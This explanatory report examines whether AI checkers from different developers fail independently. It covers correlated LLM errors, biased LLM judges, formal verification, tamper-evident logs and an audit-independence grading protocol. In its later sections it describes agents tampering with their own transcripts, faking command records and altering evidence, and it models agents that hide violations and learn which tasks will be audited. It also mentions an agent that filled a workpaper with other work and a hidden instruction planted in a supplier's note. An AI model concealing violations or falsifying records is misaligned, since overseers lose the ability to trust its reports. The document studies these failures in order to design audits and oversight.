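A company that wants a second checker with different weaknesses will probably look first for a model from another developer. Models from different developers do make somewhat different mistakes, but they still share far more errors than chance would predict. Having the same developer explains only a small part of the overlap in models' errors.

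### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from 2024. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

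One reason models make the same mistakes is that some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested legal knowledge and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models went with more shared errors. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about seven points, while higher accuracy raised it by about one. One HELM pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection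 between them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that coming from different developers is weak evidence that two models are independent, because developers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test on the same benchmarks.

Two accurate models can also agree often simply because both are usually right. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed a measure that removes this chance agreement and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only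 slightly more overlap, so difficulty explained little of the trend. All 130 models were released by early 2025, so the result can't show whether the trend has continued.

### Judges that favour similar models

Models favor text from other models that make similar mistakes, as well as their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models from 2024 judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

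All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that proving similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

Kim and colleagues show one way such a bias can arise. They used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the judge's developer. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

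If a company asks a second model to grade its AI auditor's findings, the second model may approve a false duplicate because it misreads the delivery notes in the same way as the auditor did. If the second model is weaker than the auditor, it may also reject a real duplicate that it couldn't have found itself.

### Nine judges from seven developers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The models' main task was to read two short texts and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

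Kohli simulated how well the panel would have done if each judge had kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others.

| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Comparing texts, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
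| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than independent voting would have scored, and it never clearly beat its best member. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and inferring each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which weighted judges by how their errors correlated, closed 21% on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another. Using only the best judge isn't an easy alternative, because identifying that judge requires a set of items with known answers.

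The Colombian law test gave a similar result with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but counting votes could not show which one.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than expected. In the first collection, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) similarly found that when a model made the same error consistently, models from other developers also made it more often than chance would predict.

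Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. When Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time, so those items deserved a closer look. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software translation project in which the team tried a second model just to save money. The second model disagreed with the first on one piece of code, which exposed a faulty translation that had already passed the team's checks.

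Drawing judges from different developers made little difference to the panel. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel fell from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

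Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, since people often disagreed about the right label too. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided the equivalent of only 2.7 independent votes.

### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

Lower error correlation is useful only if it leads to fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured both in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims from five datasets were true. The datasets included simple facts, common misconceptions and questions about short passages. The researchers then counted false agreements, where two models accept the same false claim.

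The researchers took each model's verdict both from its own yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They fitted the probes to claims with known answers, using two methods. One compares the average activity for true claims with the average for false ones. The other is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

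The comparison between families used the probes. With the first method, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% within families. With logistic regression, the error correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42 within them), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

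The slight rise came from weaker models. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement under logistic regression was 8.4% in both groups. The one-point gain under the first method remained, but it wasn't statistically significant among models of similar size. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models shared a family.

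Other studies also found only a modest drop in correlation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it for 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges, first collection | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen's 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
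| Chen's 15 models, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett's 15 models, first probe method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett's 15 models, logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The formula for joint misses also applies to false agreement, and it shows why a drop in correlation of this size reduces false agreement so little. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of the false claims. Their individual error rates would produce 4 points of that even if their errors were unrelated. Replacing the second checker with an equally accurate one from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers the figure to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, the figure returns to 9.8%. Improving both original checkers until each accepts only 15% would lower it to 6.8% with no change in correlation.

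A mediocre checker is still useful if its errors are unrelated to those of the system it checks, but errors made by models from different developers are usually far from unrelated.

Accuracy also explains why the probes did better than the models' own answers. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers so that the same share were "true" as with the probes, false agreement under the first method was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Unrelated errors would produce 9.3 percentage points of the false agreement for the answers and 5.4 for the probes, while correlation accounted for 4.0 and 3.7 points. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they were trained on claims with known answers.

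Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure closer to an audit. Two roles proposed quotations for and against a claim, and a program checked that each quotation appeared in the evidence. An auditor then judged what each quotation established, without knowing which side it was meant to support. Code computed the verdict from the remaining quotations, or gave no verdict if none remained.

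With the open model Qwen 3.5 27B in every role, 79% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 77% when Google's Gemma 4 31B was the auditor. Using an auditor from a different model family also didn't make the verdicts more independent of those from a single Qwen model that read the same evidence. With 300 claims, the experiment could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about six points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

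### A test that needs no answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, which a company doesn't know in the middle of an audit. Gorbett and colleagues developed a partial solution that pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. Each checker judges the two claims separately, and a checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two checkers both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one.

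Two checkers might judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Suppose both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true claim. An observer without the answers would see both checkers contradict themselves on the same six pairs, and could conclude that they falsely agree on at least 6% of the pairs, though the real figure is 10%.

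In the other four pairs, both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one. The test can't detect these errors because the answers are consistent, just as they would be if both checkers had got the pair right. No analysis of the verdicts alone could tell the two cases apart.

The share of errors the test detects depends on the checkers. Models tend to answer yes too often, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the test detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. With probes, it detected 5% to 77%. A checker trained to answer consistently will rarely contradict itself, even if it is often wrong, so a lack of contradictions is not good evidence that two checkers are right.

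In the invoice audit, a company could ask two checkers whether invoices 4471 and 4471-A bill the same delivery and, in separate sessions, whether the invoices bill different deliveries. The company has to word the questions so that the correct answer to exactly one of them is yes. If 4471-A covers part of the first delivery plus some new goods, a checker could reasonably say yes to both, and the contradiction would not show that the checker made a mistake.

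The test is least useful for the claim that there are no other duplicates. If two checkers overlooked the same seven invoices, both would wrongly accept "there are no others" and reject "there is at least one more", so their answers would still be consistent.

### Finding the claims most likely to be wrong

The contradiction test gives only a minimum number of shared errors, so a reviewer also needs a way to find the rest. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that uses the internal activity of both models to rank the claims they both accept by how likely each is to be false. When tested on the kinds of claims it was trained on, the detector ranked a random shared error above a random correct claim 82% of the time with the first probe method (guessing would give 50%). On kinds of claims it hadn't seen, this fell to about 65%.

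For simple factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of the detector's ranking found 78% of the shared errors. When the detector was trained on other datasets instead, the same amount of review found 38%.

A detector that read both models did slightly worse than one that read only the better of the two, so it was picking up each model's own signs of error. A simpler method, which needed no examples of shared errors, ranked first the claims where either probe was least certain. With logistic regression probes, this ranking reached 77% and the trained detector reached 73%. With the other probe method, the detector did better, reaching 82% while the ranking reached 71%.

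An audit department would need access to a model's internal activity to use either ranking. It can get that access by running an open model on its own computers, but developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't normally give it to customers. To train the detector, the department would also need past claims of the same kind that are known to be true or false.

### When a different model did help

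In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, and least when a model checked its own solutions. They tested 37 models from 2024 and 2025 on nine sets of problems. One model solved each problem, and then the same model or another one accepted or rejected the solution. They measured the benefit by how much more often the accepted solutions were right than the solver's solutions in general.

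Lu and colleagues' results also support choosing a checker by how closely its solutions resemble the solver's, instead of by its model family. Even among checkers from other families, those with more similar solutions accepted more wrong answers. The families in the study also didn't correspond exactly to developers, since Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 counted as different families although Alibaba developed both. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles, where it can be easier than solving, than on questions that depend on knowing a fact.

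Song tested a mixed pair of reviewers on the documents and code with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did one review each and together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. A lightweight outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a fresh session of Opus.

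Outside models also made their own kind of error, in which they appeared to report real features or tools as non-existent. This happened in 136 cases, about 7% of their false alarms. An outside checker might likewise report a new accounting standard as invented because the standard came out after the checker was trained.

Chen's experiments show that the quality of the added model matters. Across all 455 possible panels of three from the 15 models, a majority vote on hard questions was on average ten points less accurate than the panel's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when Chen selected six models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average.

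A checker can help without being stronger than the model it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that a different model of similar size helped identify wrong answers to knowledge questions. In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the failures were independent. The result depended far more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompt.

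Mixing models therefore helped most when they were about equally accurate, or when a disagreement led to a further check instead of being settled by a vote. For the invoice audit, this favours having a second strong model redo the work without seeing the first model's results, and a person settle any differences, over taking a majority vote among models of mixed quality.

### From quizzes to audit work

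None of these studies measured error correlation on audit tasks. Most used short questions with a fixed set of answers, while an auditor has to decide which of several hundred files to open. Most of the models tested were also at least a generation older than those now on sale.

The format of a test can change how often models fail together. Chen asked models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two ways. When the models chose from a list of options, at least one got each question right. When they had to write their own answers, they all failed the same ten questions (12.7%). Options give each model a chance to guess correctly, so with many models at least one usually does. An audit has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every checker misses the same fault.

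When two models are both wrong, their mistakes can be easier to notice in open-ended work than on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice question has few wrong answers, so both models may pick the same one. Two models that misread a contract may describe it differently, and a reviewer who compares their reports can notice the discrepancy. Comparing reports doesn't reveal problems that both models miss.

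The overlap probably also varies with the claim being checked. Comparing two account numbers depends on the documents at hand, so shared gaps in training should matter less. Deciding whether a clerk's email "verified" new bank details depends more on what a model has learned about what counts as verification. The Colombian law results suggest that models from many developers could reach the same wrong interpretation.

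Huang and colleagues' tests on financial audit tasks also suggest shared weaknesses. They tested eleven models from eight developers, and few attempts passed on accounts receivable or revenue. Two models from different developers would therefore often both fail in these areas. The pass rates don't show whether the two would make the same mistakes. If they did, comparing their workpapers wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

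A different model also can't supply evidence that the first one lacked. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a specification, a reviewing model from another family can only compare code with code and can't tell what the program was supposed to do.

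## What can be checked without relying on a language model?

A deterministic check is a fixed procedure, such as a recalculation or a database match, that gives the same answer whoever runs it. It involves no language model, so it can't repeat a model's misreading of a document, and anyone who doubts the result can run it again. In the invoice audit, these checks can confirm most of the facts, but they can't show the cause or whether the remedy will work.

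### Checking the invoice finding with ordinary software

A program can check that the 14 duplicates exist by doing a three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the invoice and the delivery note. If the company paid two invoices for one delivery, the second payment is a duplicate. The false duplicate has two delivery notes, so the program clears it. The program can also compare each payment with a statement sent directly by the bank and add up the loss.

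Ghanem and Al-Bander consider this kind of fraud in a hypothetical audit of a procurement agent. They conclude that rule-based matching is certain to catch a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, while a second agent from the same model family may miss it for the same reason as the first. They analysed the design rather than running a trial, and their conclusion holds only if the matching rule is correct.

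A deterministic check that gets a case wrong will get it wrong every time. The company's payment software was already running such a check when it paid the duplicates. It compared invoice numbers character by character, so it let 4471-A through.

A program can check the claim that there are no other duplicates by matching all 10,000 invoices in seconds, without skipping any. If it matches on deliveries, it will find duplicates that came in under a second supplier number. But it won't find a consultant's bill that the company paid twice, because consulting work has no delivery note. The program therefore supports only the narrower claim that no two payments in these records are for the same delivery.

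A program can also confirm that the policy cited in the report exists, that it was in force on the payment dates, and that it contains the quoted words. The same check against the published judgment would have exposed the invented quotation in Deloitte's report. But an accurate quotation can mislead if the next sentence contains an exception, and a text search can't settle what a vague word like "verify" requires.

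The cause is harder to check, because rerunning the payments through a corrected matching rule won't show who altered the bank details. The supplier file's change log may record which user account was used. If all the changes came from one account, that is a strong lead, but someone may have stolen its password.

People have to judge how serious a problem is and whether the recommended remedy would work. Software can calculate a loss of $60,000, but a large company might consider that loss minor if an outsider caused it and very serious if a senior manager did. If the remedy is to require a second approval for some payments, software can count how many past payments would have needed one, but it can't predict whether the second employee would check them carefully.

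### An untrusted producer and a simple checker

Checking whether two payments are duplicates is much easier than finding them, so the company doesn't have to trust the AI auditor's search. It can require the auditor to submit the two payments and the delivery note they share with each finding. A short program then looks these up in the original records and rejects any finding that doesn't match.

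Mathematicians use the same arrangement with proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq. In these programs, every step of a proof must follow from fixed rules, and a small component called the kernel checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because their hallucinations do no harm. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

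A computer can check proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. The original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

A proof can also cover every possible case, which a claim like "there are no others" requires. Software developers often look for bugs by fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A crash proves there is a bug, but a million runs without a crash don't prove that the program has no bugs, just as checking a sample of invoices can't prove that the rest are sound.

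Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned fuzz tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. For each one, the team specified that the compiled program should finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

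Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of them. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory allocation. Some of the proofs therefore apply to the repaired code, and a company still running the old version can't rely on them.

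The proofs also assume a single-threaded program running on a model of Linux and of one type of processor, RISC-V, with a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the tested entry points, so the libraries may have other bugs. Even so, a third party can check these guarantees without trusting Claude or Anthropic, which isn't true of a language model's statement that it reviewed the code and found no bugs.

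### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. If the specification is wrong, a correct proof can be falsely reassuring. For example, someone could prove that the company's payment software blocks every invoice whose number exactly matches an earlier one. The proof would be valid, but the software would still pay the duplicate invoice 4471-A because its number doesn't exactly match the earlier one.

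*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, separates four levels at which things can go wrong. In the invoice case they would be:

- the property the company wants, which is never to pay for the same thing twice
- the specification, which is to block repeated invoice numbers
- the code
- what happens in reality, when money leaves the bank

A proof about the code closes the gap between the second and third levels. The company's mistake was between the first and second.

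Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, a firm that does this work, so they have an interest in making this claim, but experience elsewhere supports it. In one case they discuss, Opus 5.5 wrote a formal description of some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this a very good way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

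A proof may also cover less of a system than its users assume. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the work established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) warns that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified".

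A file can look like a proof without containing one. VeriBench, a Stanford test of how well AI agents verify software, gives the example of a Lean file that compiles, passes a few tests and contains named theorems, but has the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proofs should be. A simple search can find that word, but judging whether a theorem states a useful property of the program takes someone who understands both.

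### Who checks the checker?

The model may also write the checking program. If the company asks its AI auditor for a program to match invoices with deliveries, the check seems to depend on the model, and using a second program to check the first would have the same problem.

In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel, which people wrote long before Claude existed, checked them. The same kernel checks every Rocq user's proofs, so a fault in it would affect many people who might notice. The properties to be proved also came from existing fuzz tests, which made it harder for Claude to choose easy ones.

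An invoice-matching program has no such history, but it may be only 50 lines long, so a person can read it and test it on planted cases, such as a second bill numbered 4471-A or one under a different supplier number. Once it passes, it will treat next year's invoices the same way. A model that reviews the invoices directly may treat them differently on its next run, so testing it doesn't give the same assurance.

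The program can still contain a mistaken assumption from the model, such as that duplicates always share a supplier number. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe such specification errors as a shared component that no software inventory would list. Someone other than the AI auditor should choose the matching rule and the planted cases to guard against this.

People still have to read the definitions and theorem statements, which can be hard work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that these were harder to write than the proofs. People had to compare each one with the informal meaning in a research paper. Claude's versions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until a person could follow them. The regress therefore ends with people reading a text short enough for them to read.

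### Who could have altered the records?

A correct matching program will give the wrong answer if someone has changed the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish four levels of evidence, according to who could alter a record without detection. The table shows which alterations each level exposes.

| Alteration | Agent's own account | Provider's logs | Signed and externally witnessed logs | Records made in attested hardware |
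|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator or host rewrites the log | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The provider rewrites the log later | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The provider invents a record before signing it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Someone compromises the secure hardware | No | No | No | No |

The weakest form of checking relies only on what the agent reports about itself. Logs kept by the provider, the company that supplies the AI system, are better evidence because the agent shouldn't be able to edit them, but this depends on what the agent can access in practice. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents tampered with their own transcripts.

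A provider's logs also don't protect against tampering by people with access to the server. If the AI auditor flagged a suspicious payment in March and someone in finance deleted the entry in April, an outside auditor reading the log in May would see nothing wrong, even with the help of a better model.

The third level makes such changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a record. If anyone alters the record, its hash changes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing the March entry breaks the chain from that point on. *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft standard by Sharif (2026), uses a chain like this and makes digital signatures optional. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every later hash without being detected, unless an outside witness keeps a copy of the latest one.

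Witnessing can't show that a record was true originally. A provider could log a comparison with the bank that it never made, then sign the entry and send its hash to the witness. Attested hardware addresses this by running the agent in a protected part of the processor, which signs a statement identifying the exact program that ran. The record must then have come from that program, but it can still be wrong because the statement doesn't show that the program behaved correctly.

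The law often requires less than the third level. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident. They also warn that stronger evidence can mean keeping more personal data for longer, and suggest protecting only the records that the audit's conclusions depend on.

Several parties can also keep records of the same event. A 2026 draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, proposes that each participant in an agent's work make its own audit record, with independent third-party logging as an option. If the company, its bank and its supplier each record a payment, someone who wants to hide it has to change all three. Fortune (2026) lists five things needed to hold anyone accountable for purchases by AI agents, including tamper-evident records, limits specific to each task and a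 check before each action.

### Intact records that are incomplete

A tamper-evident record can still be incomplete. In the web measurements that Ghanem and Al-Bander report, the instrument cut some pages off at its size limit. A hash of the part that the instrument read would be correct, and a witness could confirm it, but the hash wouldn't cover the rest of the page.

Counting bytes exposed the truncated pages but would have missed most other changes. Of the 298 pages that changed between observations, 294 stayed the same length. If someone replaces a supplier's bank account number with another of the same length, the invoice file will also have the same number of rows and bytes as before. Comparing the file's hash with one taken before the change would expose it.

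The company needs to check that the invoice export is both unchanged and complete. A hash shows whether the export has changed since someone recorded the hash, but not whether it included every invoice in the first place. To check that, the checker needs a total from another source, such as the number and value of payments on the bank statement. If the statement shows 10,000 payments and the export has 8,000 rows, the export is incomplete.

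If a deterministic check reads the same incomplete export as the AI auditor, it can't detect what is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore judge a check's independence by whether it shares a data path (the route by which records arrive) with the system under audit. They also hold that if a record doesn't state what it covers, it can't support conclusions beyond what was observed.

The checking software can be incomplete too. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of AI safety filters that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, and with no warning of this. A matching program that loaded only half its rules would also report fewer problems, so its record should list the rules it applied.

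### How audits affect concealment

Agents that expect an audit may change what they leave in the records. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that can take an authorised or an unauthorised action and can put effort into hiding an unauthorised one. The provider chooses how often to audit and how heavily the agent's training objective penalises violations that audits expose.

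They find that more frequent audits deter some violations but lead the agents that still violate to hide them better. As a result, audits can catch a smaller share of the remaining violations. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a violation and loses 20 if an audit exposes it. The agent can give up 2 points to hide the violation, so that an audit detects it only 10% of the time instead of always. If the provider audits 10% of tasks, the agent does better without hiding, and the provider catches it 10% of the time. If the provider audits half of all tasks, the agent does better by hiding, and the catch rate falls to 5%. In both cases, the agent still gains from the violation on average.

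A provider that looked only at the number of violations caught might conclude that its agents were behaving better.

Larger penalties can solve this problem if some evidence survives. A fine on a person can't exceed what the person can pay, but a provider can set the penalty in an agent's training objective as high as it likes. To deter a violation, the chance of an audit has to be at least

(gain − cost of hiding) / (chance that an audit detects the hidden violation × penalty).

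The provider has to use the method of hiding that makes this figure highest. In the example, the required audit probability is (10 − 2) / (0.1 × 20), or 4. A probability can't exceed 1, so even auditing every task isn't enough. If the penalty is 8,000 points instead of 20, auditing 1% of tasks is enough.

If the agent gains 10 points from a violation and can erase all the evidence by giving up 4, no penalty or audit rate will deter it, because the violation won't be detected. The agent would have to lose at least 10 points by erasing the evidence before the violation stopped being worthwhile. This gives a company a reason to keep logs where the AI auditor can't change them, in addition to their value as evidence after the fact.

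Rare audits also fail if the agent can find out in advance which tasks the provider will audit. Suppose the agent gives up 1 point to find out. It will then violate the rules only in unaudited tasks, so the size of the penalty won't matter. To make this unprofitable, the provider would have to audit at least 90% of tasks. A company that reperforms a sample of its AI auditor's work should therefore choose the sample after the auditor has finished.

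Gans and Holden apply their model to the Hugging Face attack. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's scorer didn't make. Some agents developed ways to make a record of their commands show actions they hadn't taken. Investigators observed attempts to alter the evidence of the main violation, but the evidence survived them. Gans and Holden argue that oversight failed because the expected penalty was too small and because OpenAI had fixed the scorer in advance, which made the scorer worth learning about.

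The agents expected the penalty to be disqualification, which could lose them no more than the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing. An unauthorised attempt therefore could not leave them worse off than giving up. Gans and Holden suggest giving agents credit for stopping, which makes a violation less attractive even when the agent can erase the evidence.

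The same incentive could affect an AI auditor that lacks the records for a test. Huang and colleagues found that agents in this position often filled in the workpaper with other work. If training gave credit for accurately reporting that the test was impossible, the agent would have less to gain from hiding the gap. However, Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that Gans and Holden's result is theoretical and that they did not test their proposals in a working company. Gans and Holden also caution that a penalty written into the training objective may not change what the agent prefers to do.

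## How can the independence of a check be graded and tested?

Professional codes treat an auditor's independence as a yes-or-no question about money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol grades it instead, so a company can compare possible checks before paying for any of them. The company has to try a check on known faults to learn how many errors it catches.

### Three scores and a grade

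The protocol, published in September 2026, scores an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence.

| Score | Who controls the auditor | Components shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The provider's logs |
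| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, developer and tools; at most a shared cloud host | Signed and externally witnessed logs |
| 3 | An auditor that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, a separate route to the data, and full disclosure | Records made in attested hardware |

The grade is the lowest score. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the audited company's model and relies on the agent's own account, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the grade is 0.

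An audit under the protocol has seven steps:

1. List the agents, their tools and credentials, and the systems they act on.
2. Record who deploys, pays, hosts and instructs each party. This gives the control score.
3. Record the components of both systems. This gives the shared-components score.
4. Collect the evidence and score each record that the conclusion depends on. The weakest of these records sets the evidence score.
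5. Probe the audited agent with known attacks and test scenarios, using a system that differs from it.
6. Have a named person, with the authority to withhold the opinion, decide on it and sign it.
7. Publish the opinion with all three scores, the grade, and the share of important records that state what they cover.

Each step leaves something that an outsider can verify, such as the contracts and payment records behind the control score.

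If either side withholds details of its components, the shared-components score can't go above 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander state this rule as "unknown is not independent". It also covers the filters and model version running at the time of the audit. Without the rule, a company could buy a second audit product that uses the same model under a different brand name and count it as an independent check. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to object.

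### What the scores would mean for missed faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how likely different arrangements would be to surface a fault that the agent had missed in their hypothetical audit of a procurement agent. The auditor must catch the fault and someone must then report it, so they multiply the two probabilities. The control score sets the chance of reporting, because a team that answers to the audited department may keep quiet about what it finds. The shared-components score sets the chance of catching the fault, which they derive from the common-cause model with a 10% miss rate for each system.

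| Score | Assumed chance of reporting | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Resulting chance of catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 46% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 5% | 85.9% |

The four types of fault require different evidence to detect. A provider's logs are enough to detect a duplicate invoice with altered bank details, or an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that stops the agent from raising a warning. Detecting that an operator rewrote the log, or that the agent and its auditor secretly coordinated, requires tamper-evident records. A fault cannot be detected if the evidence is too weak for its type.

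| Arrangement | Scores for control, components, evidence | Grade | Hidden instruction surfaced | Worst fault type surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
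| Regulator's auditor, different components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |

The 5.9% is 60% of 9.9%, and it applies equally to the duplicate invoice. Hiring an external firm that runs the same model family raises the figure only to 8.9%. An internal team that changes its components and evidence does about six times better than that firm.

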